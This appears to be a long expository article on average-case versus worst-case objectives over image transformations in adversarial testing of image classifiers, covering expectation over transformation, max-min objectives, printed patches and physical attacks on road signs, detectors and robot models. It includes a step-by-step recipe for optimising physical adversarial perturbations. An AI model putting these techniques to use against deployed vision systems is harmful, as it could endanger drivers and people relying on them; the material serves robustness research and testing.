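# Average-case and worst-case objectives over image transformations in adversarial testing

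## What is being averaged and what is being searched for

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Rotating the picture slightly, shifting it sideways or enlarging it can change the label, even though a person still sees the same thing. A tester can measure this weakness by drawing rotations, shifts and scalings at random and averaging the results, or by searching for the one that does the most harm. The two results can differ widely. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports that a standard classifier labelled 63% of test pictures correctly under random small rotations and shifts, and 31% under the worst ones a search found.

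The choice between average-case and worst-case objectives also arises when someone alters a picture, or prints a pattern on an object, to make a classifier go wrong from many viewpoints. In that setting, "worst case" often means the reverse of what it means in a rotation test, so a result can easily be mistaken for its opposite.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on one labelled picture. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label, so a probability of 0.99 means a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. An attacker keeps the network fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

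If this works, the result is an adversarial example. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it as an input $x'$ that lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an ordinary input $x$ but receives a different label. The difference between $x'$ and $x$ is the perturbation. Attackers commonly cap the change to any single pixel. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) limited this change to 16 or less in most of their experiments, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. People take a perturbation this small for faint noise, if they notice it at all.

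A transformation is another kind of change, one that rotates, moves, rescales or relights the whole view. A limit on pixel distance handles such changes badly because, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, a small rotation can look the same to a person but change the pixels a lot. Testers therefore limit transformations by their own parameters, for instance rotations up to 30 degrees. A test's transformation set is all the transformations it allows. A transformation distribution also gives each member of the set a probability of being drawn. Computing an average requires those probabilities, but searching for the worst member does not.

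An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose in advance. The difference matters on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose categories include many breeds of dog, because an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, as Kurakin and colleagues note. They also used a targeted method that aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

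Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's internals and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. An attacker with query access can only submit images and see the model's outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists six capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on predictive systems, including query access and "testing data control", the ability to add perturbations to what a deployed model receives. The list has no separate entry for control over the viewpoint, though it should have one for camera systems.

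### Why early adversarial images failed when the camera moved

Until 2016, work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed a file straight into the network. Kurakin and colleagues instead made adversarial images for Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a phone camera pointed roughly straight at the page. They used QR codes in the corners to crop and straighten the photographs, then ran the classifier on them. Among the pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it, they measured the share that it labelled correctly again once photographed, which they called the destruction rate.

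The simplest attack, the "fast" method, survived photography best. It changes every pixel once by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and at $\epsilon = 16$ photography destroyed 12.5% of its successes. The targeted least-likely-label method takes many small steps and was far more effective digitally, but photography destroyed 72% of its successes. When the researchers kept only pictures on which the attack had already worked digitally with high confidence, the figures were 5% and 88%. They attribute the difference to the many small steps, which tune exact pixel values to one another in a way that printing and photographing disrupt.

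*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a later experiment in which six images were printed and photographed with a recent phone. Ordinary one-step and many-step perturbations of up to 16 failed after printing, but they worked when the attack computed its loss on the output of the printer and camera. This conflicts with the 2016 experiment, where the fast method survived printing well. The reason is hard to identify because the later experiment used only six images and different equipment. In both experiments, an attack's success on the digital file was a poor guide to its success once printed.

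In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) varied distance and angle on purpose, which neither of the previous two did, with stop signs and a moving car in mind. They attacked YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene, printed the altered signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For a many-step attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at the nearer distance to 86% at the farther one. The opposite happened with the fast method against a separate traffic-sign classifier. It produced coarser patterns, and its destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back. A perturbation seems to work over a range of distances that depends on how fine its pattern is.

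The group then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector rarely misidentified the sign. In one run it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued from this that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would be at little risk.

The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggests. YOLO detected only 65% of the *unaltered* printed signs at half a metre and 28% at a metre and a half, so the effect of an attack would be hard to see. Lu and colleagues also concede that their attack was inefficient, since it disturbed the detector's entire output and not just its score for stop signs. Most importantly, none of the three attacks they tried accounted for changes in view. They acknowledged this when they closed by asking whether anyone could construct examples that fool a system under most viewing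 conditions.

Within about a week, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) challenged the claim that a moving camera is safe in itself. It showed a picture of a cat altered so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat", but the wrong label held when Athalye chose the perturbation for its effect over many random rescalings, rotations and shifts. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical objects that fooled detectors, although the perturbations had to be large. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records altered road signs that fooled sign classifiers at high rates in drive-by tests. After these results it made little sense to maintain the claim, but it was still unclear which views an attack has to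 survive and how much each one counts.

### Five objectives in one notation

Let $x$ be the image and $y$ its true label. The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, for example all changes of at most 16 per pixel. Let $S$ be the set of transformations $t$, and let $T$ be a distribution over $S$. Let $A$ be a score that is higher when the attack works better. For an untargeted attack, $A$ is the loss on the true label, and for a targeted attack, it is the logarithm of the target label's probability. Setting $A$ to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure instead turns every average below into a success rate.

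| | Objective | Formula | Who sets the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | Error under random transformations | $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, A(t(x))$ | chance |
| (2) | Worst-case transformation search | $\max_{t \in S} A(t(x))$ | the attacker |
| (3) | Expectation over transformation (EOT) | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, A(t(x+\delta))$ | chance |
| (4) | Max-min perturbation objective | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \min_{t \in S} A(t(x+\delta))$ | an opponent of the attacker, or bad luck |
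| (5) | Joint attack | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \max_{t \in S} A(t(x+\delta))$ | the attacker |

Objectives (1) and (2) leave the picture unaltered. Engstrom and colleagues define the search as maximizing the loss over three numbers: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a rotation angle. The tester needs only query access, because they can try many combinations and look at the model's outputs.

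In EOT, the attacker must choose one perturbation before the view is drawn at random. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced EOT for white-box attackers with a target label. Its full formula also subtracts a penalty for visible change, which serves the same purpose as the limit $\Delta$. The older single-view attack is the special case in which $T$ contains only the transformation that changes nothing. A zoom of 1.002 could undo that attack because the attacker had never tried that view.

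The max-min perturbation objective scores a perturbation by its performance under the view where it does worst. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead minimize the attacker's largest loss, which becomes max-min when the loss is replaced with a score. The order of the two operations also matters, because the attacker must choose $\delta$ before the view is set. If the view were fixed and known beforehand, the attacker could tailor a perturbation to it and would do at least as well.

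In the joint attack, the attacker chooses both the rotation and the pixel perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues tested a version that adds the perturbation after rotating the image, $t(x)+\delta$, whereas a printed object would have the perturbation first and the rotation second. The accuracy losses from rotation and perturbation roughly added up.

Some of the five values have a fixed order. For any perturbation, the minimum over views cannot exceed the average, and the average cannot exceed the maximum. So, for the same picture, score and permitted changes, (4) is at most (3), and (3) is at most (5). Likewise, (1) is at most (2), and (2) is at most (5), provided that $\Delta$ includes leaving the picture unchanged. (2) and (4) have no fixed order, although both are called worst case.

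The word "average" also needs care, because published figures average over several things at once. Engstrom and colleagues' 31% is a worst case over transformations and an average over test pictures. Kurakin and colleagues use "average case" to mean pictures chosen at random, but the camera always faces the page, so they do not average over viewpoints. Wang and colleagues take the worst case over categories of transformation, such as rotation or lightening, and average within each category, so a perturbation that fails at one particular angle can still score well.

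The choice of score changes the average too. Suppose the classifier gives the attacker's target label a probability of 0.999 in nine views and 0.0001 in a tenth. The attack succeeds in nine of the ten views, but its average log-probability is about −0.92, worse than the −0.69 of a perturbation that gets 0.5 in every view. EOT in its published form averages log-probabilities, so it already penalizes a view where the target label's probability is near zero more than an average of successes and failures would.

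### "Worst case" in two opposite senses

The "worst" transformation means different things in the two objectives. In a worst-case transformation search, the attacker looks for the transformation that most harms the classifier, such as the angle at which it mislabels an ordinary picture. In the max-min perturbation objective, the worst transformation is the one that most weakens the perturbation, such as the angle at which the classifier still recognizes an altered stop sign. The attacker wants a perturbation that leaves no such angle.

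When a paper leaves the sense unclear, a reader can ask what would happen if the transformation set grew, say from 30 degrees of rotation to 40. A search over the larger set can only find equal or greater harm, so the classifier's reported accuracy stays the same or falls. The max-min score can only stay the same or fall, which makes the *attack* look weaker. (Both hold exactly only if the search is complete.)

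A careless search can also make either the classifier or the attack look more robust than it is. It overstates the classifier's robustness when a tester misses the worst rotation of an unaltered picture, and the attack's robustness when an attacker checks a perturbation against too few views and misses the one where it fails.

### Two perturbations compared

In a hypothetical example with ten transformations, perturbation A always succeeds under nine of them and never under the tenth. Perturbation B succeeds with probability 0.7 under each, and its failures come from camera noise and similar effects. If all ten transformations are equally likely, A's average success rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.7, so an attacker who maximises the average picks A. Under the least favourable transformation, A's success rate is 0 and B's is still 0.7, so an attacker who uses the max-min perturbation objective picks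 B.

Whether A or B does better in practice depends on how often the tenth view occurs. If it makes up a share $q$ of all views, A's success rate is $1-q$, while B's stays at 0.7, so B is better once $q$ exceeds 30%. The equally weighted average sets $q$ at 10%, and an attacker who relies on A is assuming that the true share is no more than three times that.

The single-view success rate is also not always the relevant measure. Suppose a camera takes ten frames, each under a different transformation, and B's failures are independent.

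| What the attacker needs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a frame drawn at random | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Success in the least favourable frame | 0 | 0.70 |
| Success in a frame of the attacker's choice | 1 | 0.70 |
| Success in at least six frames of ten | 1 | 0.85 |
| Success in all ten frames | 0 | 0.03 |

B's guarantee looks good for any one frame but almost disappears over ten, so a test that reports only a single-frame figure, whether average or worst-case, can mislead readers about a system that combines frames.

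### Which objective fits which situation

The usual example for EOT is a road sign passed by cars. The attacker alters the sign once and cannot control the distance, angle and light at which each car records it. If harm grows with the share of misread frames, the average is the right measure, provided the distribution resembles real traffic. The average is less suitable when a controller combines frames. The rolling majority vote that Lu and colleagues propose starts while the sign is still far off. If A's tenth view is the distant one, its failures cluster at the start of the approach, and A loses the early votes despite its 90% success rate. A car that brakes after one correct detection is even harder to fool because the attacker must make it misread every frame, so the max-min perturbation objective is a much better guide in that case. For an unaltered sign, error under random transformations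 estimates how often cars will misread it, and a worst-case transformation search shows whether they will misread it from any angle.

When an image is shown to a camera, the objective depends on who chooses the view. A person trying to get past a recognition gate can tilt the print, step back and try again, and needs to succeed only once. This is the joint attack, or a worst-case transformation search if the print is unaltered. Perturbation A would then be the natural choice, because the attacker can avoid its bad view. In the threat that Kurakin and colleagues describe, the attacker displays the print but the victim takes the photograph, so the attacker no longer chooses the view and the problem becomes EOT again.

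Some defences randomly rotate or rescale each picture before classifying it. The defender chooses the distribution of transformations, but each draw is still random, so the attacker can optimise for the average over that same distribution. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues conclude that random input transformations are not a secure defence. Engstrom and colleagues do use random transformations as a defence, by classifying several rotated and shifted copies of a picture and taking the most common label. However, they tested it against an adversary who could only rotate and shift the picture, so the result can't be assumed to hold against one who also optimises a perturbation against the vote.

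The max-min perturbation objective matters for such a defence when the defender can respond to the attack. An operator who learns that A fails at a certain angle can mount a second camera there, which raises $q$ as far as the operator likes. No program can choose the transformation perfectly for an unknown picture, because finding the one that restores the true label would require knowing the label. The attacker can therefore count on B's 0.7 in any single view, even against an opponent better informed than a real one.

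## Choosing the transformations and their probabilities

In the comparison of perturbations A and B, the ten transformations and their probabilities were given. In a real test, the tester has to choose the limits of the transformation set and, for an average-case objective, the probabilities too.

### How a rare angle affects each objective

Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly at any rotation up to 28 degrees in either direction, and wrongly at any larger one. Three reasonable tests give different results:

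| Rotations in the test | Error under random rotations | Label under the worst rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25°, all equally likely | 0% | correct |
| Up to 30°, all equally likely | 6.7% | wrong |
| Up to 30°, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10° | 0.2% | wrong |

Raising the limit from 25 to 30 degrees turns a perfect worst-case result into a failure, but it raises the average error by less than 7 points, and hardly at all if large angles are rare. The same contrast applies to an attacker, as perturbation A showed.

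If a tester allows too wide a range of angles, the worst-case result may come from an angle that no camera will ever record. An average, by contrast, can hide a failure at an angle that is rare in ordinary use but easy for an attacker to produce.

Giving every transformation the same probability isn't a neutral choice, because the weights depend on which quantity is uniform. Suppose a car drives towards a sign at constant speed and films it from 50 metres down to 10. Half of the frames come from beyond 30 metres, where the sign appears less than a third as wide as it does at 10 metres. If a tester instead draws the sign's apparent width uniformly, from a fifth of its final width up to all of it, those distant views get only a sixth of the weight. The two distributions can give very different averages, but they have the same worst case because they cover the same set of transformations.

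### The ranges published with EOT

Athalye and colleagues used three distributions: one for flat images, one for simulated 3D objects and one for objects they meant to print. They sampled each parameter independently and uniformly from its range, except the Gaussian noise. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 is about 26 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| Parameter | 2D images | Simulated 3D objects | Printed 3D objects |
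|---|---|---|---|
| Size | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Shift | anywhere within the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Plain background, per colour channel | none | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Lighting, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Lighting, multiplied | none | none | 0.5 to 2.0 |
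| Colour error per channel, added | none | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Colour error per channel, multiplied | none | none | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | none | 0 to 0.1 |

The extra rows for printed objects cover effects that the simulation left out. The lighting terms represent brighter or dimmer surroundings, and the noise term represents noise from the camera's sensor. The colour terms change red, green and blue separately because the 3D printer's colour errors differed from one print to the next. An earlier attack on face recognition with printed eyeglass frames used a fixed map of the colours the printer could produce. Athalye and colleagues argue that modelling colour errors as random works better when the printer is inconsistent.

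An object can face any direction, but the farthest camera is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, so the object's apparent size changes by only about a fifth. Descriptions of these objects as adversarial from every viewpoint therefore cover only this narrow range of distances.

The paper warns that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, resisting rotations up to 30 degrees takes less visible change than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together. It also warns that no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. An attacker therefore can't include every transformation, at least if the alteration has to stay hard to notice.

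EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Athalye and colleagues call their model of rendering and photography crude, although their printed turtle still fooled the classifier under very different lighting. They suggest that an expert model the conditions more precisely for a stronger guarantee. They also expect that a finer model of the printer's colours would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

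### What a mismatch costs: the "Jacks of All Trades" study

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of a mismatch between the attacker's distribution and the one the camera produces. They studied patches, printed patterns that an attacker can place in any scene and make as conspicuous as they like. For each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet categories, they optimised a patch to make ResNet50, a standard classifier, output that category. They then pasted each patch into 512 test pictures.

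During optimisation, they restricted one kind of transformation to part of its range. At test time they drew from the full range, because an attacker can place a patch but cannot control the camera. They optimised and tested on the same classifier, which they regard as a best case for the attacker.

#### Rotation

For the rotation experiment, they kept the patch the same size, placed it at random and varied the largest angle used in optimisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, a later summary by the same team (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021), lists limits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 18. Widening the range raised the patch's average success over all test angles but lowered its success at its best angle. They published these results as curves, without numerical values. They tentatively suggest that different parts of a patch compete at particular angles,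 so a wide range forces a compromise that works fairly well at many angles but less well at any one of them.

An attacker who knows the camera's angle therefore does better with a narrow range, and one who doesn't should accept the lower peak.

#### Scale

In the scale experiment, the patch's edge ranged from 10% to 50% of the image's. One series of patches covered sizes from a chosen minimum up to 50%, and another covered sizes from 10% up to a chosen maximum. Patches optimised at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues attribute this to the larger patches having more pixels, so that the optimisation relies less on any single pixel and produces patterns that survive at low resolution. This fits the road-sign tests described earlier, where a coarse pattern worked better as the camera moved back.

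Scale mattered most because small patches succeeded less often than large ones whatever training range was chosen. Success fell sharply once the patch's edge was shorter than 30% of the picture's edge, which means the patch covered less than 9% of the picture's area. An attacker can fix a poor rotation range by widening it, which somewhat lowers the peak success rate. But a patch that covers only 1% of the picture has few pixels with which to influence the network, and a better training range doesn't add more.

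Fendley and colleagues also point out that a camera can always be far enough away to make the patch arbitrarily small. If the lower limit on size in a max-min test is low enough, every patch scores zero, so the limit alone can decide the result. To get around this problem, they made patches larger but partly transparent. These did as well as or better than smaller opaque patches with the same average opacity.

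#### Location

For location, they compared three rules: placing the patch at the most salient spot, at a random spot, or at the least salient spot. Saliency here means how strongly the pixels in that place influence the network's output. The table gives average success for the 15 target categories in the middle of the ranking:

| Placement during optimisation | Tested at most salient spot | Tested at random spot | Tested at least salient spot |
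|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

The study concludes that attackers lose very little by placing patches at random during optimisation, which is true of the first two columns but not of the least salient spot. There, a patch placed at random during optimisation does 12 points worse than one optimised for that spot. Among the 15 least successful categories the gap is wider, at 24% for random placement against 50%. An attacker who can only reach an unimportant part of the scene would therefore do better to optimise the patch for that part.

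The target category affected success more than location did. With random placement in both stages, the average success rate was 95% for the 15 easiest categories and 35% for the 15 hardest. If a published test covers many transformations but only one target label, much of its result may be due to the choice of label.

#### How wide is wide enough

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared three widths of transformation range using patches placed inside 3D reconstructions of real scenes. They optimised each patch from a single starting view, using one of the three ranges, and then moved the virtual camera. The weak range allowed rotations of 5 degrees and size changes of 5%. The strong range allowed rotations of 20 degrees and scales from 0.7 to 1.25, and the very strong range allowed rotations of 30 degrees and scales from 0.6 to 1.4.

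Patches optimised without EOT almost never worked away from the starting view, and the weak range helped only slightly. The strong range helped a great deal, but the very strong one didn't consistently improve on it. The number of random views per optimisation step also doubled from each range to the next, from 4 to 8 to 16, so some of the improvement may have come from averaging over more views.

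Yuan and Zhang also tested the components separately. Geometric changes alone gave nearly the full benefit across viewing angles. Blur, noise and compression alone gave almost none, as did reduced camera resolution. The full mixture did better than geometry alone only when the distance changed. If there is time to model only one component carefully, geometry is probably the best choice.

### When the transformations are unknown in advance

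Sometimes the attacker can't list the transformations. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) considers this case for a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that an attacker adds to every picture, for example with a transparent sticker on the lens. Weather or handling may alter the sticker, so the transformation applies only to the pattern, and the classifier receives $x+t(\delta)$ instead of $t(x+\delta)$.

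The RobustUAP method can optimise the pattern for a known set of transformations. If the set is unknown, it instead uses random combinations of three general operations, which change the picture's frequencies, geometry and colours. These operations come from PRIME, a method for training classifiers on varied pictures. Each random transformation applies three operations in a row, any of which may leave the pattern unchanged.

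Xu and Singh then tested the patterns on changes they had not optimised for. The figures below are the share of random transformations under which a pattern still fooled Inception v3 on more than 60% of test pictures:

| Optimised for | General mix | Small rotations, shifts and similar changes | Fog | Snow | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mix | 68.4% | 58.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% | 73.3% |
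| Fog | 1.5% | 0.1% | 95.2% | 69.5% | 3.9% |

The pattern optimised for fog also worked on snow, which looks similar, but it was nearly useless against rotations and compression. The pattern optimised for the general mix scored at least 58.3% in all 17 tests, but it scored 16 points lower on fog than the fog pattern. On small rotations and shifts, it scored 28 points lower than a pattern optimised for them, which scored 86.4%. The rotation experiment with patches showed much the same trade-off.

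The result is encouraging for an attacker, with some reservations. PRIME had already shown that its operations prepare a classifier for frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, so these changes were not an independent test of the three operations. Xu and Singh also simulated everything, because they lacked the equipment to print transparent stickers.

Their method includes a sampling guarantee that is easy to over-read. To estimate a success share to within $\psi$, with probability at least $1-\phi$, a tester needs

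$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

random transformations. With both set to 0.05, this gives 738. But the guarantee concerns the distribution from which the tester draws, and more draws can't correct a distribution that differs from the real one.

### Four sources of a distribution

A tester can set ranges by hand, measure one camera set-up, collect photographs or render a 3D scene.

| Source | Main strength | What the tester still has to guess |
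|---|---|---|
| Uniform ranges | cheap and easy to repeat | the limits and the probabilities |
| Measured camera geometry | accurate position and colour for one set-up | how the set-up will vary |
| Real photographs | lighting, printing and camera effects all together | what happens in views nobody photographed |
| 3D rendering | any viewpoint on request | how often each view occurs, and how distant objects really look |

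#### Uniform ranges

Uniform ranges are still common, but they vary considerably between papers. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, uses rotations up to 15 degrees, scales from 0.9 to 1.1 and brightness factors from 0.8 to 1.2. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), on traffic lights, allows only 10 degrees of rotation in the picture plane and 5 about the other two axes, but brightness factors from 0.4 to 1.6. *Vision Transformers* (2025) uses rotations up to 20 degrees and patch sizes from 25% to 125% of the original.

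Such numbers are easier to judge in physical terms. A scale range of 0.9 to 1.1 corresponds to a car moving from about 12 metres to 10 metres away from a sign. The test images therefore cover only a very short stretch of road, unless the original pictures already show signs at many distances.

Sampling each parameter independently also misses the links between parameters. A distant object is usually both smaller and blurrier, but independent draws often produce a small, sharp one. *AdvDyn* (2026), an attack on infrared cameras, accounts for such links by adding blur when the target is small and more noise when the scene is complex. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, fits the patch's geometry and colour to each input and randomizes only the variation between captures.

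#### Measured camera geometry

If the camera is fixed, the tester can measure much of the transformation. *TRAP* (2026) uses a printed patch to attack robots whose model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The patch lies flat on a table, so its position and shape in the image can be described by a homography, a 3×3 matrix that maps each point on a flat surface to a point in the image. A small neural network models how printing and photography change the patch's colours.

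*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler colour model for the same kind of attack. It fits a third-order polynomial to a printed colour chart photographed by the robot's camera, then keeps that fit fixed while optimising the patch. Calibrating colour this way seems worthwhile, since *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* identifies printing distortion as the main obstacle in its experiment.

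Both robot attacks also use EOT for the variation they do not measure, which in the second attack is random brightness and noise. The measurements are valid only while the camera and table stay in place. A moving camera requires many such measurements. The *REAP* (2022) benchmark provides them for traffic signs, with separate geometry and lighting for each of 14,651 signs in road photographs.

#### Real photographs

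An attacker can also optimise directly over photographs of the real object, which include effects that nobody thought to model. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) describes RP2, an attack on traffic signs, as more realistic than simulated EOT because it uses real photographs. Athalye and colleagues object that this approach needs many photographs for each new object and does not extend easily from flat signs to solid shapes.

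*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a method called D2P. Its developers printed and photographed a large set of images, then trained a network to imitate how this process changed them. They then applied EOT to the network's output and tested the printed results every 15 degrees from −60 to 60.

A collection of photographs also reflects the photographer's habits. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, did not look for extreme angles or lighting, so an attacker who fitted a distribution to their photographs would learn nothing about those conditions.

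#### 3D rendering

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that stretching a flat picture can't fully reproduce a change of viewpoint. To measure how much this matters, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. They then recreated the same camera positions both by warping the flat patch and by rendering it inside a 3D reconstruction.

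| Views | Success in photographs | Predicted by flat warping | Predicted by 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Beyond 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All views | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Flat warping was badly wrong for close, oblique views. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the warped overlay keeping a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses at such angles. That can't fully explain the error, because real patches worked well at the same angles from slightly farther away. Over all views, flat warping was off by only 6 points because its errors partly cancelled out. An overall match with photographs is therefore weak evidence that a distribution is right in detail.

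The reconstruction was the less accurate of the two at long range, where it overestimated success. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, also find that simulated patterns look different from real ones at a distance, which they say partly explains why earlier attacks performed poorly there. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports more clutter, motion blur and perspective distortion in real robot scenes than in simulated ones.

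#### Fitting the probabilities

A tester can use a renderer to produce any view, but not to find out how common that view is. In Yuan and Zhang's driving scenes, attack success was asymmetric around the starting view because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. A symmetric range of 20 degrees either way may therefore give half its weight to viewing angles that never occur as the car drives past.

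Some work learns the probabilities in order to find where a classifier is weak. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* searches for a distribution of viewpoints that raises the classifier's loss, with a term that keeps the distribution spread out, and then trains the classifier on it. The follow-up, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), represents this distribution as a mixture of bell curves and shares it among objects of the same category. Averaging the loss over such a distribution gives an objective between the average case and the worst case. Because the distribution is chosen to raise the loss, this average does not estimate everyday failures.

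The 2026 robot attacks fit colour and geometry to real captures, but they don't estimate how often each view occurs. For an average-case test of a road sign, a tester could estimate this by logging the distance and angle in every frame of some ordinary drives, then sample views from the log. A worst-case search would still need limits wider than the logged ranges, since an attacker may create views that ordinary drives never include.

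### Signs of a bad choice

One warning sign is a success rate that collapses just outside the chosen range. The cat picture that lost its false label at an enlargement of 1.002 is an extreme case. A tester can check for this by plotting the success rate beyond each limit, for example up to 40 degrees after optimising for 30. A gradual decline is less worrying than a sudden drop because it makes small errors in the chosen limit matter less.

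The same check should include kinds of transformation that the attacker left out. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes patches designed to keep working when their scale changes. In the paper's hardest tests with real people, the patches failed under most shifts and rotations.

In a worst-case search, the tester should record where in the permitted range the worst transformation falls. If it is at the largest permitted angle for almost every picture, the result depends largely on the limit the tester chose. This is acceptable when the limit has a physical basis, such as a mount that stops the camera from tilting further. Otherwise the tester should report the worst case at several limits, so that readers can see how much the result changes if the limit is, say, 25 or 35 degrees instead of 30.

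## Maximising the average effect over random transformations

After choosing a distribution of transformations, the attacker looks for the perturbation that works best on average over it. The attacker usually cannot compute this average exactly, because most such distributions contain infinitely many transformations. EOT estimates the average from a few random draws, improves the perturbation slightly, and repeats with new draws.

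### One step of EOT

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cat "desktop computer" at any rotation up to 30 degrees. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw some transformations at random, say ten angles.
2. Apply each one to the current version of the picture, which gives ten rotated copies.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to "desktop computer".
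4. For each copy, compute the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels of the *unrotated* picture.
5. Average the ten gradients and change the pixels slightly in that direction.
6. Move any pixel that has left the valid brightness range back to the nearest valid value.

Step 4 works because the chain rule passes through the rotation. If brightening a pixel in one corner of a rotated copy would help, the calculation traces that pixel back to the part of the original picture it came from. Changes that help at some angles and hurt at others tend to cancel in the average, while changes that help at most angles add up. With $x'$ for the altered picture, $y'$ for the target label and $n$ for the number of draws, the estimate is

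$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\log P(y'\mid t(x'))\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}\log P(y'\mid t_i(x')).$$

The attacker needs a usable derivative for every transformation. Rotation and brightness changes have one, but JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A common workaround is to train a small network to approximate the transformation and differentiate the network instead.

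Replacing transformations with networks trained to imitate them can make an attack much weaker. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a classifier that randomly transforms each picture before labelling it. They used only transformations with exact derivatives, so that they could compare attacks with and without imitation networks. The attack with exact derivatives cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 26%. Using imitation networks for most of the transformations cut it only to 65%, so a tester who relied on them would have overstated the classifier's accuracy under attack by 39 points. Even ignoring the transformations when computing the gradient worked better, reducing accuracy to 41%. The imitation of cropping was especially poor, because the network could use only pixels fewer than 11 places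 away and a crop moves parts of the picture much farther than that.

### The penalty on visible change

With its penalty written out, the EOT objective is:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y'\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big].$$

LAB is a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour, arranged so that colours an equal distance apart look about equally different to a person. Ordinary red, green and blue values lack this property. The number $\lambda$ sets how much success the attacker will give up for a less visible perturbation.

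The penalty compares the altered and original pictures after the transformation, because a camera or a person sees the transformed versions. This matters most for 3D objects, where $x$ is a texture, the flat colour pattern that a renderer wraps around a shape. Any part of the texture that is hidden in every view can change by any amount without adding to the penalty. The attacker can estimate both terms of the objective from the same sampled transformations.

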